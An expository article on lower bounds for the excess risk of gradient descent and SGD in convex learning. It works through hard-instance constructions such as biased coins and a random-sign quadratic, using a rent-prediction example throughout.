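# Lower bounds on the excess risk of stochastic gradient descent in convex learning, and how hard instances are constructed

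## Convex learning, gradient descent and what a lower bound claims

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model to data one training example at a time. After each example, it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error on that example. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) does the same with the average error over all the examples. Both methods work on the training data, but their users care about the error on new data. A method's excess risk is how much its error on new data exceeds the smallest error that any allowed parameters would give.

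An upper bound guarantees that a method's excess risk is at most a certain amount on every problem of a given kind. To prove a lower bound, one constructs a particular problem, called a hard instance, and shows that the method's excess risk on it is at least a certain amount. When the two bounds agree, nobody can improve the guarantee without adding assumptions. The results below concern convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl, so any point of zero slope is a minimum of the whole function. A method therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it can still train too little or fit the training data too closely.

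### The learning problem

A letting agency wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from d measurements, such as its floor area and its distance from the centre. The measurements form a vector x, rescaled so that its length is at most 1, and the rent is rescaled to a number y between −1 and 1, where 0 is the city's average rent. The agency's model is a vector of weights w, and its prediction is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. Each flat is an example z = (x, y). The loss f(w; z) measures how badly w predicts y from x. Two common choices are the absolute error |⟨w, x⟩ − y| and half the squared error, ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)².

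Stochastic convex optimisation is the general form of this problem. It has a set of allowed parameters, in most of the literature the unit ball of all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and a loss f(w; z) that is convex in w for every example z. An unknown distribution D produces n independent examples, the sample S = (z_1, …, z_n). The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from D, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the sample:

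F(w) = E[f(w; z)]

F_S(w) = (1/n) · [f(w; z_1) + … + f(w; z_n)]

The agency can calculate F_S from its files, but not F, the average error over flats that have yet to come on the market. If w⋆ minimises F over the ball, the excess risk of w is F(w) − F(w⋆). This compares w with the best weights in the ball rather than with perfect prediction. If rents depend partly on chance, F(w⋆) is itself well above zero.

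Proofs of convergence rates need a limit on how fast the loss or its gradient can change, and the literature uses two such conditions. A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(w; z) − f(v; z)| ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v, which caps its slope at L. It is smooth with constant β if its gradient changes at a bounded rate, ‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖. The absolute error is Lipschitz with L = 1, but it is not smooth for any β, because it has a kink where the prediction is exactly right and its gradient jumps there from −x to x. Half the squared error is smooth with β = 1, and inside the ball it is also Lipschitz with L = 2, because the prediction is never off by more than 2. At a kink, where the gradient does not exist, the algorithms use a subgradient, which is the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. In the calculations below, L is 1. Two points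 of the ball are at most 2 apart, so the excess risk never exceeds 2, and an upper bound of order 1 is uninformative.

The number of measurements d may be far larger than n, and in this regime the setting differs from older learning theory. In supervised classification, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, meaning that the empirical risk approaches the population risk at all parameters at once. In *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues found that convex problems can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails. Some parameters may then do very well on the sample but badly on new data, so how an algorithm reaches its answer matters a great deal.

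### The two algorithms

Both methods start at w_1 = 0 and take T steps of size η:

GD: w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η∇F_S(w_t))

SGD: w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η∇f(w_t; z_{i_t}))

Here i_t is the index of the example that SGD uses at step t, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. One-pass SGD uses each of the n examples once. Multi-pass SGD goes through them again, in the same order or a new one. Another variant draws an example at random from the sample at every step. With the absolute error, an SGD step moves the weights by −ηx if the prediction for the flat was too high and by +ηx if it was too low, however large the mistake. With the squared error, the step is proportional to the mistake. A step of GD computes n gradients, while a step of SGD computes one.

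Theoretical work usually takes the average of the iterates, w̄ = (w_1 + … + w_T)/T, as the output, but in practice people commonly keep the last iterate. When L = 1, each step has length at most η, so the parameter can travel at most ηT in total. The literature measures the length of training by this training horizon ηT more than by T alone.

Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, do not project onto a ball and assume only that the starting point is within a constant distance of w⋆. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, caution against reading too much into overfitting without projection. In the one-dimensional example they discuss, GD overfits once the parameter has grown to order √n, where losses are so large that no method could learn, and they attribute the failure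 to the problem rather than to GD. Lower bounds for smooth and nonsmooth losses are therefore proved under partly different assumptions.

### Splitting the excess risk

Let ŵ be the output of some algorithm and w_S an empirical risk minimiser (ERM), that is, any parameter in the ball that minimises F_S. Adding and subtracting terms gives

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) = [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w_S)] + [F_S(w_S) − F(w⋆)].

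The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which is positive when the parameter does worse on new data than on the sample. (Some papers define it with the opposite sign.) The second is the optimisation error, which is never negative and measures how far the empirical risk is above its minimum. The third is at most zero in expectation, because F_S(w_S) ≤ F_S(w⋆) when w_S minimises F_S, and E[F_S(w⋆)] = F(w⋆) when w⋆ does not depend on the sample. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected generalisation gap plus the expected optimisation error. A large gap can still occur with a small excess risk, because an ERM can fit noise in the sample, which makes the third bracket strongly negative.

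Uniform stability gives a way to bound the generalisation gap. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one of the n training examples changes the expected loss of its output on any single example by at most ε. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the examples. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) prove in *Train faster, generalize better* that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm lies between −ε and ε, adapting a theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002).

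### The upper bounds

For the first pass of SGD there is a direct route that needs no split. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on example z_t at w_t. Projection never moves a point further from w⋆, and ‖g_t‖ ≤ 1, so

‖w_{t+1} − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w⋆‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w⋆⟩ + η².

By convexity, f(w_t; z_t) − f(w⋆; z_t) ≤ ⟨g_t, w_t − w⋆⟩. When we substitute this and sum over the n steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first, which is at most 1, and the last, which we can drop. The sum of the n differences f(w_t; z_t) − f(w⋆; z_t) is therefore at most 1/(2η) + ηn/2.

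Up to this point the argument concerns only the examples in the sample. The step to new data is that w_t depends on z_1, …, z_{t−1} alone. To w_t, the example z_t is fresh, so f(w_t; z_t) has the same expected value as F(w_t). Divide by n, and use the fact that a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values:

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ 1/(2ηn) + η/2.

With η = 1/√n the right-hand side is 1/√n. With rents scaled to run from −1 to 1, an agency with 10,000 flats on file gets an expected error within 0.01 of that of the best weights, regardless of the number of measurements. The result goes back to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin and is usually called online-to-batch conversion.

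The same calculation with F_S in place of F bounds the optimisation error by 1/(2ηT) + η/2 for any T, both for GD and for SGD that draws examples at random from the sample. It does not bound the population risk after the first pass, because at step n + 1 the algorithm reuses an example that w already depends on. For this reason, Chewi (2026) limits SGD to n steps in *Lectures on Optimization*. Bounding the population risk of longer training requires a stability argument.

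For smooth losses Hardt and colleagues compare two runs on samples that differ in one flat. If η ≤ 2/β, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never increases the distance between two parameters. The runs drift apart only when SGD uses the flat that differs, which happens in about T/n of the steps, and then by at most 2η each time. The generalisation gap is therefore of order ηT/n, and the excess risk satisfies

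E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) = O(1/(ηT) + ηT/n).

For SGD the bound has an extra term η, but this is no larger than ηT/n once T ≥ n. The first term of the bound falls with training and ηT/n grows, and both depend on η and T only through the horizon ηT. They balance at ηT = √n, where the bound is again of order 1/√n. With 10,000 flats that is a horizon of 100, which GD can cover in 100 steps of size 1 or in 10,000 steps of size 0.01.

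Kinks spoil the comparison of the two runs. Suppose their weights are nearly equal and the true rent of a flat lies between their two predictions. One run then moves by −ηx and the other by +ηx, and they end up as much as 2η apart although both used the same flat. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, show that such steps add at most 4η² to the squared distance each time, so that T of them contribute at most 2η√T to the distance. For Lipschitz losses with kinks their bound is

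E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) = O(η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n).

At T = n and η = 1/√n, the first term equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. Reducing each of the first two terms to 1/√n requires both η ≤ 1/√(nT) and η ≥ √n/T, which is possible only if T ≥ n². The agency would have to take 100 million steps of size one millionth.

One pass of SGD on the absolute error with η = 1/√n thus has two valid upper bounds, 1/√n from the fresh-sample argument and a constant from stability. Since both hold, the excess risk is at most the smaller one, and the larger one is not evidence that the method overfits. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) prove in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that stability bounds are useless in the first pass but tight from the end of the second. The upper bounds alone could not show this, because a growing term such as ηT/n may reflect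 real overfitting or a loose proof, and only a lower bound can show which.

### For each setting, some bad distribution

An upper bound covers every distribution, and a lower bound asserts that one exists. The order in which the quantities enter is part of the theorem. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, first fix η, T and n, and only then produce a convex Lipschitz loss and a distribution on which GD with those settings overfits. The general form is:

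for every η, T and n there exist f and D such that E[F(ŵ)] − F(w⋆) ≥ c · r(η, T, n),

where c is a positive constant and r is the rate in question. Since f and D come last, they may depend on η, T and n. Zhang and colleagues' instance for smooth losses makes the dependence visible, because the number ηT stands in the formula for the loss, and a different horizon means a different loss. The reverse order, "there exist f and D such that for every η, T and n", would be a far stronger statement. It would describe a single city in which the agency does badly whatever settings it picks, and these theorems assert nothing of the kind. Some of them hold with probability at least one half over the sample instead of in expectation. Excess risk is never negative, so a bound of that type also gives one in expectation, at half the size.

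The weaker order is still enough to settle whether an upper bound is tight. Any proof that used only convexity and the Lipschitz or smoothness constant would also apply to the hard instance, so no such proof can improve on the rate r by more than a constant factor. The upper bounds above do not contain d, so a hard instance may use as many coordinates as its proof requires.

The theorem does not determine how well the method does on a particular real dataset. If an agency trains with η = 0.01 for 10,000 steps, the theorem implies that a bad distribution exists for those settings, but it gives no information about rents in the agency's own city. A distribution that is bad for n = 100 also need not be bad for n = 10,000. On any fixed distribution, the excess risk may shrink faster than the worst-case rate as data accumulate.

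Burla and Livni respond to this objection. They construct an instance on which every ERM is likely to fail, and they grant that ERMs need not fail on every convex problem. They study the worst case because some methods, including one-pass SGD and ERM with a suitable penalty on the size of w, succeed on *every* convex problem with a sample size that does not depend on d. It is then fair to ask whether another method shares that guarantee, and a single instance is enough to show that it does not. The argument is sound for comparing guarantees, but it does not help predict the error on a data set very different from the instance.

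Lower bounds also differ in which methods they cover. A bound for one algorithm does not rule out another algorithm doing well on the same distribution. On the instance of Amir and colleagues, GD with T = n and η = 1/√n has excess risk of constant order, while one-pass SGD with the same step size and number of steps has excess risk of order at most 1/√n, as it does on every instance. The sample therefore contains enough information to achieve low excess risk, but GD fails to do so.

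A lower bound for all algorithms concerns the information in the data. Its proof must use a family of distributions and show that every method does badly on at least one of them. Chewi explains that in plain optimisation, for any single function, the algorithm "output its minimiser" is correct without making a query. Likewise in learning, a method that ignores the data and always returns the best weights for one particular city is perfect in that city. For convex Lipschitz losses, the resulting lower bound is of order 1/√n, the rate that one-pass SGD attains.

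## A biased coin: why no method beats 1/√n

To show that no method can guarantee a better rate than the 1/√n of one-pass SGD, one parameter and a coin are enough. Suppose every flat in a city rents at either the top or the bottom of the scale, +1 or −1, and the agency's records contain nothing that tells the flats apart, so that x = 1 for all of them. The agency then has to make the same prediction w, between −1 and 1, for every flat. If z is the rent, the absolute error |w − z| equals 1 − zw. The constant 1 has no effect on the excess risk, and dropping it leaves the loss

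f(w; z) = −zw, for w in [−1, 1].

This loss is linear, so it is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and its gradient is constant. A lower bound for it therefore applies to smooth losses as well as losses with kinks.

The rents follow a slightly biased coin. Its direction v is either +1 or −1, and its bias δ is a number between 0 and 1. A rent is +1 with probability (1 + vδ)/2 and −1 with probability (1 − vδ)/2, which gives z the mean vδ. The population risk is F(w) = −vδw, the best parameter is w⋆ = v, and

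F(w) − F(w⋆) = δ(1 − vw).

The excess risk is 0 at the correct end of the interval, δ in the middle and 2δ at the wrong end. We can let the agency know the loss, the value of δ and that v is one of two directions. It then only has to use its n flats to learn which one.

### From learning to guessing

Any learning method for this problem is also a way to guess v. Let ŵ be the method's output, and guess +1 with probability (1 + ŵ)/2 and −1 otherwise. If the true direction is v, this guess is wrong with probability (1 − v·E[ŵ])/2. Comparing this with the excess risk gives

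E[F(ŵ)] − F(w⋆) = 2δ · (probability of a wrong guess).

A method with low excess risk in both directions would therefore guess the direction well in both cases, so no such method exists if the data do not allow good guesses. Statisticians call this argument the two-point method. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) treats it as the simplest case of a more general technique that goes back to Le Cam (1973) and Yu (1997).

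The same reduction works for other pairs of losses. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010) measure how far apart two population risks are by the smallest sum, over all w, of their excess risks at w. If a parameter's excess risk on one problem is at most a third of this smallest sum, its excess risk on the other is at least two thirds of it. For the two coins the sum is δ(1 − w) + δ(1 + w) = 2δ at every w, so lowering the agency's excess risk in one city raises it by the same amount in the other.

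### How well n tosses reveal the direction

Let P be the distribution of the whole sample when v = +1, and Q its distribution when v = −1. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. "The agency guesses +1" is one such event, so

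P(guess −1) + Q(guess +1) = 1 − [P(guess +1) − Q(guess +1)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

This holds for every rule, including one that uses its own random numbers, because those have the same distribution in both cases. The average of the two error probabilities is at least (1 − TV(P, Q))/2. Multiplying by 2δ shows that the expected excess risk, averaged over the two directions, is at least δ(1 − TV(P, Q)). The same bound therefore holds in the worse direction.

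What remains is an upper bound on TV(P, Q) for n tosses. For one toss the distance is δ. The distance for n tosses is at most n times as large, but this is useless here: with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.005 it gives 50, and TV never exceeds 1. Relative entropy gives a much better bound. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the sample:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P(S)/Q(S))].

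For independent tosses the probabilities multiply, so the relative entropies add up exactly. One toss contributes δ·log((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)), which is about 2δ² for small δ, and the whole sample contributes about 2nδ². Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then gives TV(P, Q) ≤ δ√n, up to a negligible correction. The expected excess risk in the worse direction is therefore at least about

δ(1 − δ√n).

This expression is largest at δ = 1/(2√n), where it equals 1/(4√n).

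With 10,000 flats, δ is 0.005, so 50.25% of the flats are expensive in one city and 49.75% in the other. The expected number of expensive flats is 5,025 in the first city and 4,975 in the second, but chance moves this count by about 50 either way. Any method the agency uses has an expected excess risk of at least about 0.0025 in one of the two cities. One-pass SGD guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 0.01 on every problem, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four, as they do for every n.

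The tosses are simple enough that we can also check how loose the proof's bound is. The empirical risk is −w times the average of the z_i, so an ERM picks the end of the interval that the majority of the flats favours. No other rule has a smaller average error over the two directions. Under the normal approximation, the majority points the wrong way with probability 31%, which gives an expected excess risk of 0.0031. The bound from Pinsker's inequality is therefore about a fifth below the true value. We can also avoid total variation and work directly with how far a sum of random signs strays from its mean, which is the anti-concentration argument used in the next section.

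### Why the coin must be biased, but only slightly

The tosses of a fair coin (δ = 0) carry no information about a direction, but the population risk is zero for every w, so every method has zero excess risk. An ERM still goes to one end of the interval. With 10,000 flats its empirical risk is about −0.008 on average, so it has a generalisation gap of 0.008 and no excess risk. A strongly biased coin is also easy, because the majority is almost never wrong. The table gives the results for an ERM with n = 10,000.

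| Bias δ | Probability that the majority is wrong | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no direction is wrong | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 40% | 0.0020 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.0032 |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 0.0009 |
| 0.05 | 0.00003% | 0.00000003 |

The hard cases are those with δ near 1/√n, where a mistake is both likely and costly.

The two coins must also lean in opposite directions, which is easy to get wrong. In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) use the same loss −zw, but let an adversary replace a fraction γ of the sample and limit the variance of the gradients instead of the slope of the loss. In one of their two distributions, z is 1/√γ with probability γ and 0 otherwise. In the other, the nonzero values are +1/√γ and −1/√γ, equally often. They argue that the adversary can make the two indistinguishable, and conclude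 that an excess risk of order √γ remains however large the sample is.

The argument as written has a gap because the second distribution has mean zero. Every w is optimal for that distribution, so a method that always outputs w = 1 has no excess risk in either case. The bound still holds if we replace the second distribution with the mirror image of the first. In both cases the adversary can then make the samples look alike by flipping the sign of about half of the nonzero values, and the two excess risks at any w add up to 2√γ. If the adversary controls 1% of the data, the excess risk is about 0.1 or more for one of the two distributions, however much data we collect.

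### Why one dimension is enough

The coin argument also works in the unit ball of any dimension d. With the loss −z·w_1, which depends only on the first coordinate, the lower bound of 1/(4√n) holds for every d, as does the upper bound of 1/√n. The proof does not assume that the method uses gradients, so it covers ERM, regularised methods, SGD with any number of passes, and any other rule that maps n examples to a parameter.

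Nemirovski and Yudin proved a lower bound of order 1/√n in their book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983). It holds on the unit ball of any norm, provided the slope of the losses is measured in the matching (dual) norm. For noiseless problems they used a different argument, which *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) describes as "counterfactual". They fixed an algorithm and a history of its queries and the answers, then constructed a function that agreed with every answer but that the algorithm had not yet minimised. The 2010 paper replaces this argument with a guessing problem.

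Dimension does matter when the set of allowed parameters and the limit on the slope do not match. Suppose the allowed set is a cube, with each of d weights anywhere in [−1, 1]. Each weight has its own coin, biased in its own direction, and each example shows one toss z of a randomly chosen coin i, with loss −z·w_i. The gradient still has length 1. But each coin now gets only about n/d tosses, so a bias of about √(d/n) is too small to detect reliably, and the excess risk is also of order √(d/n). With 10,000 examples and 100 weights, √(d/n) is 0.1, ten times 1/√n.

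Agarwal and colleagues prove this bound with losses of the form |w_i ± ½|. They choose a large family of direction vectors, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of their coordinates. Fano's inequality, the counterpart of the two-point bound for many candidates, then limits how well a method can identify the right vector. For dimensions below 11 they use a single coin. Their bound scales with r·√(d/n), where r is the half-width of the largest cube that fits inside the allowed set. For the unit ball, r = 1/√d, so the dimension cancels and the bound is again 1/√n. The result also holds for methods that see the complete loss function of each example, so higher derivatives would not help.

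Levy and Duchi (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Geometries for Gradient Methods*, use a formula that covers many coins at once. If weight j may range over [−a_j, a_j] and the slope in that coordinate may be as large as M_j, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least

(a_1M_1 + … + a_dM_d) / (8√(n log 3)).

With one coin and a_1 = M_1 = 1 this is about 0.12/√n, half of what the direct calculation gave. If gradients have length 1, we can take a_j = 1 and M_j = 1/√d on the cube, so the sum is √d. On the unit ball we can take a_j = M_j = 1/√d, so the sum is 1. This is consistent with the bound of Gao and colleagues on the Euclidean ball, which grows like √(d/n) even without an adversary. They toss all d coins in every example, so their gradients have length √d, and rescaling them to length 1 removes the factor of √d.

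SGD reaches the best rate, up to a constant, on the ball and the cube, but not on the set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. On that set, if each coordinate of the gradient is between −1 and 1, a variant of gradient descent called mirror descent, which measures distances differently, has an error of order √(log d/n). Levy and Duchi show that gradient methods based on Euclidean distance can be worse than the best possible by a factor of √(d/log d). They prove this for regret, which is the method's total loss during training minus that of the best fixed parameter.

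### An instance that stays hard as n grows

One can object that the bias 1/(2√n) depends on n, whereas a real problem does not change when we collect more data. If the agency keeps the coin with δ = 0.005 and gathers a million flats instead of 10,000, the majority is wrong about three times in ten million. The expected excess risk falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, while 1/√n is 0.001.

In *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Continuous Optimization*, Hinder and Jiang (2026) show that something similar is true of every fixed problem with finitely many parameters. For convex Lipschitz losses whose population risk has a minimiser, they construct a method for which √n times the expected excess risk tends to zero as n grows. The method needs no step size and no advance knowledge of the problem. It uses half of the sample to estimate how far the minimiser is from the starting point, then runs an adaptive version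 of SGD in a sequence of shrinking balls, each centred on the average of the previous run.

The kth ball has radius proportional to 1/k³, and its run uses a number of examples proportional to n/k². A run's error is of the order of the radius divided by the square root of the number of examples, which is 1/(k²√n). If the kth ball still contains a minimiser, the errors of earlier runs no longer matter, and those from run k onwards add up to about 1/(k√n). As n grows, the balls contain a minimiser up to larger and larger k.

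This last step requires a parameter with nearly minimal risk to lie close to a minimiser. This holds in finitely many dimensions, because a convex function rises by some positive amount at any given distance from its minimisers, but it can fail in infinitely many. Hinder and Jiang give the example F(w) = w_1² + w_2²/2 + w_3²/3 + … on the unit ball. Its minimiser is 0, but the point one unit along the ith axis has a risk of only 1/i. Even in finite dimensions the rise may be extremely slow, so the theorem gives no sample size at which the improvement begins.

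The improvement cannot be strengthened in general. For any function ρ(n) that falls from 1 to 0, however slowly, such as 1/(1 + log n), Hinder and Jiang construct a family of one-dimensional problems and a growing sequence of sample sizes n_1, n_2, … that are the same for every method. If a problem is drawn at random from the family, any method has an excess risk of at least ρ(n_i)/√n_i with probability at least 1/6, at each n_i. So for every method, some single problem in the family is hard at infinitely many sample sizes. This is close to showing that for every method one fixed problem is hard at every n, but the bound is weaker by the factor ρ and there are gaps between the n_i.

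The construction puts infinitely many coins into one problem. The direction of coin 1's bias determines whether the minimiser lies in the left quarter [−1, −½] or the right quarter [½, 1] of the interval. Coin 2 does the same within that quarter, coin 3 within a quarter of that quarter, and so on, so that together the coins determine a single point. The linear loss −zw would not allow this, because its minimum is always at an end of the interval, so coin 2 would have no effect.

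Hinder and Jiang use piecewise linear losses instead. Let coin i act on the interval [a, d], with b and c at one quarter and three quarters of the way along, and let δ_i be its bias. When the coin shows −1, the loss has slope −1 to the left of a, slope (1 − δ_i)/(1 + δ_i) between a and b, and slope 1 to the right of b. When it shows +1, the loss is the mirror image, with its minimum at d. Suppose the coin leans towards −1. Between a and b the average slope is then proportional to

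(1 + δ_i)/2 · (1 − δ_i)/(1 + δ_i) − (1 − δ_i)/2 = 0.

The expected loss is flat on the whole left quarter, so coin i does not affect which point there is best, and coin i + 1 can determine it.

The losses of later coins can reveal the directions of earlier ones. For example, a kink inside the left quarter shows how coin 1 leans. To make such leaks rare, each coin has a third value, 0, for which its loss is zero everywhere. In any example, coin i shows 0 with probability 1 − p_i, and otherwise shows +1 or −1 with bias δ_i. The probabilities are p_i = 1/(12n_{i−1}), with n_0 = 1, and each n_i is at least twice the one before. The chance that any coin after the ith shows a nonzero value in the first n_i examples is then at most 1/6. With δ_i = 1/√n_i, Fano's inequality shows that a method that sees only coin i's tosses in those examples guesses its direction wrongly with probability at least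 1/3. Allowing for leaks from later coins, the probability of a wrong guess is still at least 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

A wrong guess about coin i puts the output at least 4^{−i} away from the correct quarter. The loss of coin i has slope at least p_iδ_i outside that quarter and weight 2^{−i} in the total, which keeps the sum 1-Lipschitz. The excess risk is then at least p_i·8^{−i}/√n_i. Hinder and Jiang choose n_i large enough that ρ(n_i) is smaller than p_i·8^{−i}, so the excess risk exceeds ρ(n_i)/√n_i. For ρ(n) = 1/(1 + log n), their formula gives a first hard sample size of e⁹⁵, or about 10⁴¹. The theorem settles what one can prove about the limit of infinite data, but this instance has no bearing on any sample size anyone could collect.

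Hinder and Jiang themselves point out that in machine learning people rarely fix a problem and then add data indefinitely. Developers of large language models, for example, increase model size and data together, so each training run is a new problem. A guarantee about the limit for one fixed problem is then of no use, and the bound that applies is the one for a given n, with the coin's bias chosen according to n.

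## A quadratic with random signs: how long training overfits

The lower bound from the biased coin holds for every method, so it does not involve the step size η or the number of steps T. Hardt and colleagues' upper bound for smooth losses, of order 1/(ηT) + ηT/n, depends on both. An example with one parameter and a fair coin shows that long training can cause an error of order ηT/n, at least when the parameter is not constrained to a ball.

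Zhang and colleagues use the loss

f(w; z) = w²/(2ηT) + zw,

where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and ηT is at least 1. The second term is the coin of the previous section without its bias. The first term is a shallow bowl with its lowest point at 0. Since z has mean zero, the population risk is F(w) = w²/(2ηT), and the best parameter is w⋆ = 0. For each value of z the loss is convex, and its curvature 1/(ηT) is at most 1, so it is smooth with β = 1. Any real number is an allowed parameter.

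Completing the square shows that, up to a constant, the loss equals (w + ηTz)²/(2ηT). This is a scaled squared error for predicting a quantity that is ηT half of the time and −ηT the other half. The best prediction is the mean, 0. An ERM instead predicts the sample average, which usually differs from 0 by chance, and gradient descent moves toward that average.

### The path of gradient descent

Let z̄ be the average of the n signs in the sample. The empirical risk is F_S(w) = w²/(2ηT) + z̄w, and its minimiser is −ηTz̄. A step of GD is

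w_{t+1} = (1 − 1/T)·w_t − ηz̄.

Adding ηTz̄ to both sides turns this into a statement about the distance to the minimiser:

w_{t+1} + ηTz̄ = (1 − 1/T)·(w_t + ηTz̄).

Each step therefore shrinks the distance by the factor 1 − 1/T. From w_1 = 0, GD arrives after T steps at

w_{T+1} = −ηTz̄·(1 − (1 − 1/T)^T).

The number (1 − 1/T)^T is close to 1/e ≈ 0.37 for large T and never exceeds it. GD thus covers about 63% of the way to the ERM, and never less than that. Inserting the last iterate into F gives

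F(w_{T+1}) − F(w⋆) = ½·(1 − (1 − 1/T)^T)²·ηT·z̄² ≈ 0.20·ηT·z̄².

The square of the sum z_1 + … + z_n expands into n squares, which all equal 1, and products of two different signs, which have mean zero. The expected square of the sum is therefore n, and dividing by n² shows that the expected value of z̄² is 1/n. So the expected excess risk of GD is about 0.20·ηT/n, the same order as the growing term of the upper bound.

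Suppose the agency's 10,000 flats have random signs and 5,050 of the signs are +1, a common imbalance. Then z̄ = 0.01. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the horizon is 100, the ERM is −1 and GD stops at −0.63. By then, the empirical risk has fallen from 0 to −0.0043, but the population risk has risen from 0 to 0.0020.

Zhang and colleagues output the average of the iterates and estimate the recursion step by step. Solving the recursion exactly gives the average w̄ = −ηTz̄·(1 − 1/T)^T, which is about 37% of the way to the ERM and has an expected excess risk of about 0.068·ηT/n.

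The curvature 1/(ηT) may look arbitrary, but it's nearly the worst choice for GD. With curvature a/(ηT) for some other number a, the expected excess risk of the last iterate is about

(1 − e^{−a})²/(2a) · ηT/n.

When a is small, the quadratic is flatter, so GD ends up further from 0, but the same distance adds less excess risk. When a is large, GD soon stops moving. The expression is largest at a ≈ 1.26, where the constant is 0.204, compared with 0.200 at a = 1. At a = 0 only the random-sign term remains, and no method has any excess risk.

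The random signs still move w when it is at its best value, 0, because the slope of the loss there is z. When one parameter value fits all the data perfectly, the gradients are zero at the optimum, and the term that grows with T in the known upper bounds falls to ηT/n².

### How large a sum of random signs is

The calculation of the expected excess risk used only the second moment of the sign sum Z = z_1 + … + z_n, which is enough when the excess risk is proportional to Z². The second moment is not enough for a bound that holds with constant probability, like the one Zhang and colleagues state, because it can come entirely from rare events. For example, a variable that is 0 with probability 1 − 1/n, and otherwise n or −n, has second moment n, just like Z.

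A bound on the fourth moment excludes such behaviour, by way of the Paley–Zygmund inequality. For a variable X that is never negative and a number θ between 0 and 1, it states that

P(X > θ·E[X]) ≥ (1 − θ)²·E[X]²/E[X²].

To prove this, we split E[X] into the part from outcomes where X is at most θ·E[X] and the part from all other outcomes. The first part is at most θ·E[X]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most the square root of E[X²]·P(X > θ·E[X]). So (1 − θ)·E[X] is at most that square root, and squaring gives the result.

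Take X = Z², so that E[X] = n and E[X²] = E[Z⁴]. Multiplying out Z⁴ produces n⁴ products of four signs. A product has mean 1 if its signs cancel in pairs and mean 0 if they do not. In n of the products all four factors are the same sign z_i. In another 3n(n − 1), two different signs occur twice each, because four positions can form two pairs in three ways. The fourth moment is therefore

n + 3n(n − 1) = 3n² − 2n.

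With θ = 1/4, the inequality becomes

P(|Z| > √n/2) ≥ (9/16)·n²/(3n² − 2n) ≥ 3/16.

Z and −Z have the same distribution, so Z is below −√n/2 with probability at least 3/32, or about 0.094. The normal approximation gives 0.31 for large n, so this bound is about three times too small there, but it holds for every n. By Hölder's inequality, the same fourth moment also gives E|Z| ≥ √(n/3), or about 0.58√n, while the true value approaches 0.80√n.

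The direction of Z does not matter for the quadratic, because w and −w have the same risk. So with probability at least 3/16, the last iterate of GD has excess risk of at least about 0.05·ηT/n.

For the sign-sum step, Zhang and colleagues cite a lemma by Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*. Its proof uses a tail bound for coin tosses from lecture notes by Matoušek and Vondrák instead of Paley–Zygmund. For an even number n of fair tosses and t ≤ n/8, the number of heads is at least n/2 + t with probability at least (1/15)·e^{−16t²/n}. Setting t = √n/4 gives Z ≤ −√n/2 with probability at least 1/(15e), or about 0.025, which is roughly a quarter of what Paley–Zygmund gives. However, the tail bound also covers sums several times larger than √n, while Paley–Zygmund with these moments stops at √n, where θ reaches 1.

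Kale and colleagues use the sign sum with a different loss, (1/(4√n) + z)·|w|. Its population risk is |w|/(4√n), which is convex. But for z = −1 the loss is an upside-down V, so the lemma does not cover the setting in which every loss is convex. If Z is at most −√n/2, the empirical risk falls away from 0 on both sides with slope at least 1/(4√n). GD then moves away from 0 by at least η/(4√n) at every step, unless it starts exactly at the kink, and reaches an excess risk of at least ηT/(16n). If Z is positive, GD moves back towards 0, so their proof needs a bound for one direction of Z.

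A small change restores convexity. In the loss

f(w; z) = |w|/(4√n) + zw

every example has a convex loss, with slope at most 1 + 1/(4√n), and the population risk is still |w|/(4√n). Whenever |Z| is at least √n/2, the pull of the signs is at least twice as strong as that of the V-shaped term. GD then moves away from 0 by at least η/(4√n) per step, in one direction or the other. With probability at least 3/16 its excess risk is again at least ηT/(16n). Rounding off the kink over the interval [−1, 1] makes the loss smooth and lowers the population risk by at most 1/(8√n), which is less than the bound once ηT exceeds 2√n.

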